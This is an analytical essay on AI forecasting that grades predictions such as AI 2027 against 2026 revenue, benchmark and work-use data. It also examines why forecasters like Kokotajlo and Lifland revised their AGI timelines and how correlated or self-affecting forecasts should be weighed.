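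Several details of the scenario matched events well. Its section on early 2026 was titled "Coding Automation", and it put Chinese AI about six months behind the leading American models, while one capabilities index implied a gap of about four months. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

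The group also listed clear misses. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and making a huge effort to acquire chips by mid-2026, but it had done neither. The leading American companies were less secure than in the scenario. The largest error was about public attention. The poll the authors had chosen to measure it showed no rise in the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem.

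An outside grader might have given a different mark, because the authors chose the measures, dropped some older predictions from the August assessment, and left out Chinese computing power for lack of data. They did publish their mistakes. Todd, who did not write the scenario, considers it one of the most accurate forecasts, but he relies on the group's own estimate of the pace.

Kokotajlo's record goes back to 2021, when he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story written before ChatGPT existed. Astral Codex Ten judged in April 2025 that he had got nearly everything right so far. The exceptions included American limits on chip exports to China, which he predicted for 2024, and AI's first victory over people at the board game *Diplomacy*, which he predicted for 2025. Both happened in 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI-written propaganda that did not appear. This verdict comes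 from someone who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. His record is also subject to selection, since he became well known partly because his story had come true, and people whose stories failed are easier to forget.

The grade for *AI 2027* covers only the gradual progress before the scenario's intelligence explosion in 2027. Someone who expected steady progress and no explosion could have written much the same account of the first 16 months. The group calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. Those dates assume that AI progress will still speed up as it does in the scenario, but on a slower schedule.

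METR's November estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic is the first evidence about that part. It surprised the authors, whose most aggressive model had put the chance of so large a speedup at about 4% at most. According to thezvi, the group thinks that if METR is right, the acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the speedup of AI research had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. It moved well ahead within three months, mostly because METR published a better-informed estimate, so the August grade for this measure was evidently very uncertain.

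Like other specialists, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected less. He predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were as low as 1.3x, so he may prove nearly right.

### Money, jobs and daily use

Revenue has exceeded expectations by even more than benchmark scores have. AI Digest's readers predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave readers a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. Epoch AI puts the true starting point at about $6.4 billion. Many readers expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion, but revenue grew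 4.8-fold.

Forecasts for 2026 may also prove too low. Cotra's median for the same three companies at the end of the year is $110 billion, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, whose median was $225 billion, thinks he may have overcorrected.

Use of AI at work has probably grown much more slowly than revenue. The panel's organisers told forecasters that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in November 2024, and the forecasters predicted that this share would double to 4%. It reached 5.7%, as the table above shows. But a newer version of the paper behind the 2% figure puts the November 2024 share anywhere from 1.6% to 6.6%, and the organisers now use the midpoint, 4.1%. Measured from there, the share grew by about 40%, so the forecasters overestimated its growth. The range is so wide, though, that they may have underestimated it.

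If the midpoint is about right, these figures suggest that AI spread to new work slowly in 2025 while existing customers spent far more on it. Revenue grew almost fivefold that year, while the share of work hours assisted by AI grew by a factor of less than 1.5. The comparison is rough because the revenue is worldwide and the hours are for the United States only.

The panel's longer-term forecast of AI use at work looks reasonable so far. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. If the share kept growing by 40% a year, it would reach 18% in about 2029.

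Most forecasters also expected no large effect on economic growth or total employment by now, and Todd writes that there has been none. They deserve only modest credit for this forecast, which was easy because people who expect AGI in 2027 and people who expect it in 2050 mostly agreed that the economy of 2026 would look fairly normal. AI Digest's readers overestimated public worry, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, when about 0.6% did.

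AI's capabilities and revenue have grown faster than most people predicted, while its use at work has probably spread at about the expected rate or more slowly. Patel had observed that AI becomes impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it later. Epoch AI thinks the survey results mostly support him, with revenue as the obvious exception.

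### From milestones to AGI dates

Giving more weight to the AGI dates of people who did well on these milestones changes little, as the 2022 tournament shows. Multiplying the probabilities in the table makes the tournament's four AI outcomes about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That looks like overwhelming evidence for the experts, but the calculation assumes that the four results were independent.

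But the four results are not independent. They all come from tests of similar models, which improved because companies trained them with more computing power and then taught them to reason step by step. Anyone who underestimated those two developments would have got all four questions wrong. Counting the four results as a single surprise of average size reduces the ratio from 65 to about 2.8.

The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 5%. Weighting the experts 2.8 to 1 raises the estimate to about 7%, and even 65 to 1 raises it only to just under 9%. Readers can use past accuracy to decide which group to trust more, but not to correct a mistake that both groups made. These forecasts are also four years old.

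The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions correlated with their views on long-range risks, such as human extinction by 2100, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who predicted early and late dates for high-level machine intelligence were about equally accurate.

People can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose AGI dates have been decades apart largely because Erdil puts much less weight on benchmark scores as evidence of how well AI can do real work. If both had predicted 40% on FrontierMath, the result could not have shown which of them was right about AGI.

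No forecast of AGI itself has yet resolved in a way that helps judge forecasters' accuracy. Cotra's forecast, which resolves this month, gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the world's leading expert in every field by the end of 2026. If no such AI appears, as she expected, the result will barely distinguish her forecast from one of 0.1%, because the lower forecast gave that outcome only 1.05 times the probability hers did.

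A forecast about the speed of AI research could be more informative. In a small pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

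The two-year period must begin by January 2027 to finish before 2029, so almost all the remaining chance depends on the next two years. Anthropic's pace of 1.9 times its old rate would not be enough if it stayed the same. If the extra speed doubled every year, the pace would average about 3.1 times the old rate over 2027 and 2028, just above the threshold. This comparison uses Anthropic's own index and a more recent starting point than METR's question does. A clear yes to METR's question would still test the argument for near dates much better than another benchmark record, because people who expect AGI in 2027 and people who expect it decades later disagree about the answer.

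## What does it mean when forecasters change their dates?

Forecasters may change their dates because of new evidence, because time has passed without AGI, or because other forecasters have changed theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have kept an unusually full public record of their changes. Their dates for AGI moved earlier for years, later during 2025, and earlier again in 2026, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Many other forecasters reacted to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently.

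### Eight years of medians

Most of the table comes from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The milestone is AGI unless the table lists another.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 (machines as intelligent as people) | No record |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 (high-level machine intelligence) | No record |
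| November 2020 | 2030 ("point of no return") | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 (transformative AI) |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 (TED-AI) | January 2035 (TED-AI) |
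| April 2026 | About mid-2029 (TED-AI) | About mid-2033 (TED-AI) |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (TED-AI, range for all six authors) | Same range |

The first two dates are guesses based on the chances Kokotajlo gave for 2040, which were 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020. Part of the 20-year jump during 2020 may also come from a change of milestone, since people could lose control of events before or after AGI arrives. The April 2026 dates come from subtracting the year and a half that the AI Futures Project said its medians had moved.

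Between 2021 and April 2025, the gap between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's median forecasts shrank from 31 years to three, almost entirely because Lifland changed his. He had started from a rule of thumb that people interested in AI safety tend to expect AGI too soon. In 2022 he admitted that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

Both men then moved their dates later during 2025, as did others. News that makes a very early date less likely can also make a fairly early one more likely. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave a lower chance that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. It also described a reasonable case that the year's results made automation by 2033 more likely, since METR's trend had held up, but concluded that the case against this was stronger.

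In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. Much of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. METR's report contradicted that assumption 11 months later. In August 2026, Kokotajlo still gave a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) only an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. By 10 November, both thought 2027 likely.

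### What the newspapers got wrong in January 2026

The December 2025 model led to several news stories about a delayed apocalypse. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that the group had moved its forecast for automated coding from 2027 to the 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. The group complained of similar errors in The Guardian, The Washington Post, Inc and the Daily Mirror.

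The old date, 2027, was the group's most likely year, not its median. The articles presented the new dates as Kokotajlo's view, but those dates came from running the model with the median inputs of Lifland, who had always expected AGI later. The comparison therefore mixed up two statistics and two people's views. Some of the articles also implied that the group had been confident about 2027.

Comparing each man's median with his own earlier one gives a smaller change. Kokotajlo's moved two and a half years, from about mid-2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved three and a half, from about mid-2031 to January 2035. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the group's dates were already "longer than 2027 when we published", so readers had reason to doubt the comparison with 2027.

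The AI Futures Project acknowledged that the mistake was easy to make, because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It changed its website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. The dates had moved later, as the newspapers reported, but nine weeks after the correction the group moved them a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

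### When should a forecast change?

A forecaster who expects next year's news to raise, on average, their probability of AGI by 2030 already has a reason to raise it today. A coherent forecaster's probability today is the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. The online discussion *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* calls such a sequence of probabilities by its mathematical name, a *martingale*.

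The average change a forecaster expects to make must be zero, but the most likely change need not be. Suppose AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, and the forecaster learns only whether it has arrived. The average forecast arrival date is then always ten years away. Each year there is a 90% chance that AGI doesn't arrive and the date moves one year later, and a 10% chance that it arrives nine years earlier than forecast.

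| | At the end of 2026 | A year later, without AGI | Two years later, without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | 34% | 27% | 19% |
| Median date | Mid-2033 | Mid-2034 | Mid-2035 |

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it hasn't already arrived, has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. At the start of 2027, the forecaster would put the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 at 34%. During 2027 that probability has a 90% chance of falling to 27% and a 10% chance of rising to 100%, so the average is still 34%. The median arrival date doesn't follow a similar rule. It stays about six and a half years away, so it moves one year later for every year without AGI, even though the forecaster's view of the technology never changes.

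A forecaster who keeps the same date for years may have become more optimistic. Kokotajlo's median forecast stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, while the time left until then fell from about four and a half years to two and a half.

The passage of time explains little of why he later lengthened his timeline, and most of the change came from new evidence and a new model. His median moved 29 months later in the roughly ten months between April 2025 and January 2026. If he had given AGI the same chance of arriving each year, time alone would account for only ten of those 29 months. Even ten is too many, because he thought AGI in 2025 was very unlikely and so learned almost nothing when the year ended without it.

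There is also a limit to how likely forecasters should think it is that their own probability will rise sharply. Joe Carlsmith, writing in 2023 about the risk of catastrophe from AI, explained that people should give at most a 50% chance that their probability will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. In general, someone whose probability is p should give at most a p/c chance that it will ever reach a higher level c.

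In 2021, Lifland gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, which implies a chance above 50% by 2036. Under this limit, a rise that large had at most about a one in five chance of happening, if his first estimate was sound and the two milestones are close enough to compare. That is some evidence that he started too low, but not proof.

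Lifland's medians also moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of such a run would have been 1 in 32. A run like this suggests that a forecaster is reacting too little to each piece of news and should have moved further at the start. But Lifland's five changes were not independent, because much of the news behind them had the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models. The run also did not continue in the rest of 2025.

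Forecasters can also overreact, which makes their probabilities swing back and forth. If a coherent forecaster starts at probability p, the squared changes in that probability add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the question is settled. For a starting probability of 50%, the total is 0.25. A swing of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so about six such swings are normal, and a forecaster who regularly makes many more is probably overreacting. It would take 2,500 one-point changes to reach the same total. This test does not work for medians, so the series above does not show whether Kokotajlo and Lifland overreacted in 2025 or 2026.

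### One report, many revisions

Lifland and colleagues changed their dates within five days of METR's report, which they named as the biggest single influence. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster killing very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones described fears that a government would be overthrown by May as an outlier even among people worried about AI.

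Zvi Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his dates, because he thought the acceleration was already obvious. He argued on his blog that anyone making a major change now must have been mistaken before. Staff at AI companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up, and Anthropic had recently estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. On 18 November, he repeated that many of the revisions should have come months earlier, but worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

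Mowshowitz's criticism is fair if it is aimed at people who ignored Anthropic's statements. But a company about to sell shares has reasons to exaggerate its progress. METR's staff had not expected much acceleration either, and they saw data that outsiders could not. Their confirmation was new evidence, and it should have mattered most to people who had distrusted the company. Mowshowitz himself still puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, lower than the people he thinks were slow to change.

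Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that the reaction had gone too far. He was changing his mind too, since he had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. His first objection is that METR studied the automation of AI research, which is only part of the way to AI that beats experts at everything. METR's work therefore gives no new evidence about whether progress will stall between those two milestones, as someone might expect, for example, because data from other fields is hard to collect.

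He also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He calculates that if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast.

He also criticizes the staff surveys. He calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using the best models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, and to overall progress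 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

Multiplying Tadepalli's two effects gives a pace of about 1.4x, near the bottom of METR's range of 1.3x to 3x and well below its central estimate. The OpenAI survey leaves out any help from GPT-5.2 itself, and Tadepalli accepts that the true effect at Anthropic was probably larger. His argument is a good reason to doubt that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, but it does not explain all of the acceleration METR measured.

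Tadepalli calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". Some of the evidence that month did not support earlier dates. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's. Naam concluded from OpenAI's data that AI was far behind the forecasts at real work. A forecaster who moved their date a year earlier because of Anthropic's results should have moved it at least partly back because of OpenAI's, unless they had already expected OpenAI's results.

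### Is agreement independent evidence?

The November post had six authors, and all of them expect an SAR in 2027. They built one model together and used the same report, so these are not six independent forecasts.

A standard formula shows how much agreement is worth when forecasters tend to make the same errors. If the errors of n forecasters all have the same spread, and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

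n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth less than two. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI forecasts, but the forecasters' own accounts suggest that it is high.

Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. That August he reported a date of late 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom the AI Futures Project lists as a co-author of its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Lifland thinks he moved his own dates in mid-2024 at least partly because he spent time around people who expected AGI sooner. When the group shortened its dates in April 2026, it gave some weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner. A commenter on that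 update first placed his own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then decided they were close to Lifland's and added that his views were not very stable.

The people who produce the evidence belong to the same circle. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. According to Mother Jones, one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to step aside.

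Deferring to a better-informed colleague can make a forecast more accurate, but it becomes a problem when a reader counts the same opinion twice. In November 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2030 and Lifland's was 2035. If each had moved halfway towards the other, both medians would have been around mid-2032, and their agreement would have looked impressive even though neither had learned anything new about AI. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* recommends that people who have not formed their own view name the person whose view they are using. That would let readers discount repeated opinions.

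Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way. In August 2026, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident after three ways of forecasting the Automated Coder "independently" gave him basically the same answer. But he had chosen the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues admitted that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results first. Less than three months after Kokotajlo noted the agreement, METR's estimate of the speedup still took him by surprise.

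### Can a forecast change the outcome?

A forecast that AGI will arrive soon may bring it closer by giving investors a reason to fund the companies building it, which can then buy more chips. Jonas Vollmer, one of the team behind *AI 2027*, works for a venture capital firm that invested early in Anthropic, according to Astral Codex Ten. Governments may also respond by racing each other to build AGI. Antena 3 reports that the US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in May 2025 when he talked about an AI arms race with China.

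The authors hope for the opposite response. Their November post called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Kokotajlo had testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September. Many people inside the companies want at least the option of slowing down. Zvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for a slowdown yet, and they wrote that competition stopped any company or country from slowing alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By early December, Amodei had published a second essay on pacing, and OpenAI had proposed a technical measure of its models' progress that could help with it, according to Zvi's *AI #197*.

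A forecaster who wants to predict what will really happen has to allow for such responses. Take the earlier example of a milestone with a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 unless a slowdown delays it, and suppose that the chance of a slowdown is half of whatever probability f the forecaster publishes. The published forecast is then correct only if

f = 0.60 × (1 − 0.5f)

which gives about 46%. If the forecaster published 60%, the chance of a slowdown would be 30% and the milestone's true chance would fall to 42%. If the forecast mainly encouraged investment and racing, the correct number would instead be higher than 60%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how strongly companies or governments respond to AGI forecasts.

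The AI Futures Project avoids part of this difficulty by assuming no deliberate slowdown, though its forecasts can still affect the outcome by attracting extra investment. The assumption also makes the forecasts harder to check. If the companies slow down in 2027 and no SAR arrives, the group can say its condition was not met, and its critics can say the AI would not have been ready anyway.
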